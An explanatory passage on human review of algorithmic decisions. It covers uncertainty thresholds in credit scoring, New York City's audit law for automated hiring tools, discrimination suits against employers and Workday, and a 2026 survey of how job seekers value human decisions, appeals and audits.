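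H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the predicted probability of default, and H reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 50%. If the threshold for H were 0.9, the system would intervene whenever p was between about 32% and 68%.

Models tend to be less certain about groups that are rare in their training data. If a system hides its uncertain predictions, members of these groups more often face slower reviews and the varying judgement of individual officers. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful discrimination. They think warning flags carry some of the same risk but are easier to defend, because the reviewer still sees the prediction. Whether flags improve decisions is uncertain.

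### Automated hiring in US law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit and notify applicants. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) point out in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* that the notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives its managers real discretion may therefore escape the audit.

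Employers also face lawsuits over automatic rejections. In 2023, iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal age-discrimination claim. *Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether software suppliers can be liable too. Derek Mobley says Workday's screening tools rejected him because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed him to sue Workday as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. If the agency theory succeeds, suppliers will have their own reason to care whether employers review the software's recommendations.

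### What job seekers want

Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much applicants care about human decisions and rights of appeal. They asked 1,919 US job seekers to make eight choices each between two hypothetical hiring systems. They randomly varied who made the decision, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and which safeguards it offered. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people would choose a system.

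| Feature | Increase |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a person decides, rather than AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a person decides, rather than AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A person reviews a rejection on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Someone independent audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

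Applicants valued having a person make the decision about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. They valued an audit, which New York requires, much less than an appeal.

Applicants valued an appeal about as much when the system's error rate was 30% as when it was 10%. Any change was smaller than the 5 points that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The same was true of the human alternative and the bias audit. The preference for a human decision was, if anything, weaker at the highest error rate, at 23.9 points compared with 28.5 at the lowest. If people wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more when the system made more mistakes, so Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that applicants value fair procedure partly for its own sake. They acknowledge that people may instead doubt an appeal would work at an employer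 whose system makes so many mistakes.

Appeals in the experiment were free and instant, and nobody knew how accurate the human reviewers were. A successful appeal is a low-side override, meaning that a person accepts an applicant the system would have rejected, and it helps only applicants who appeal. An employer that tracks how these people perform can learn about some of the applicants its system wrongly rejects, but not about qualified applicants who never appealed.
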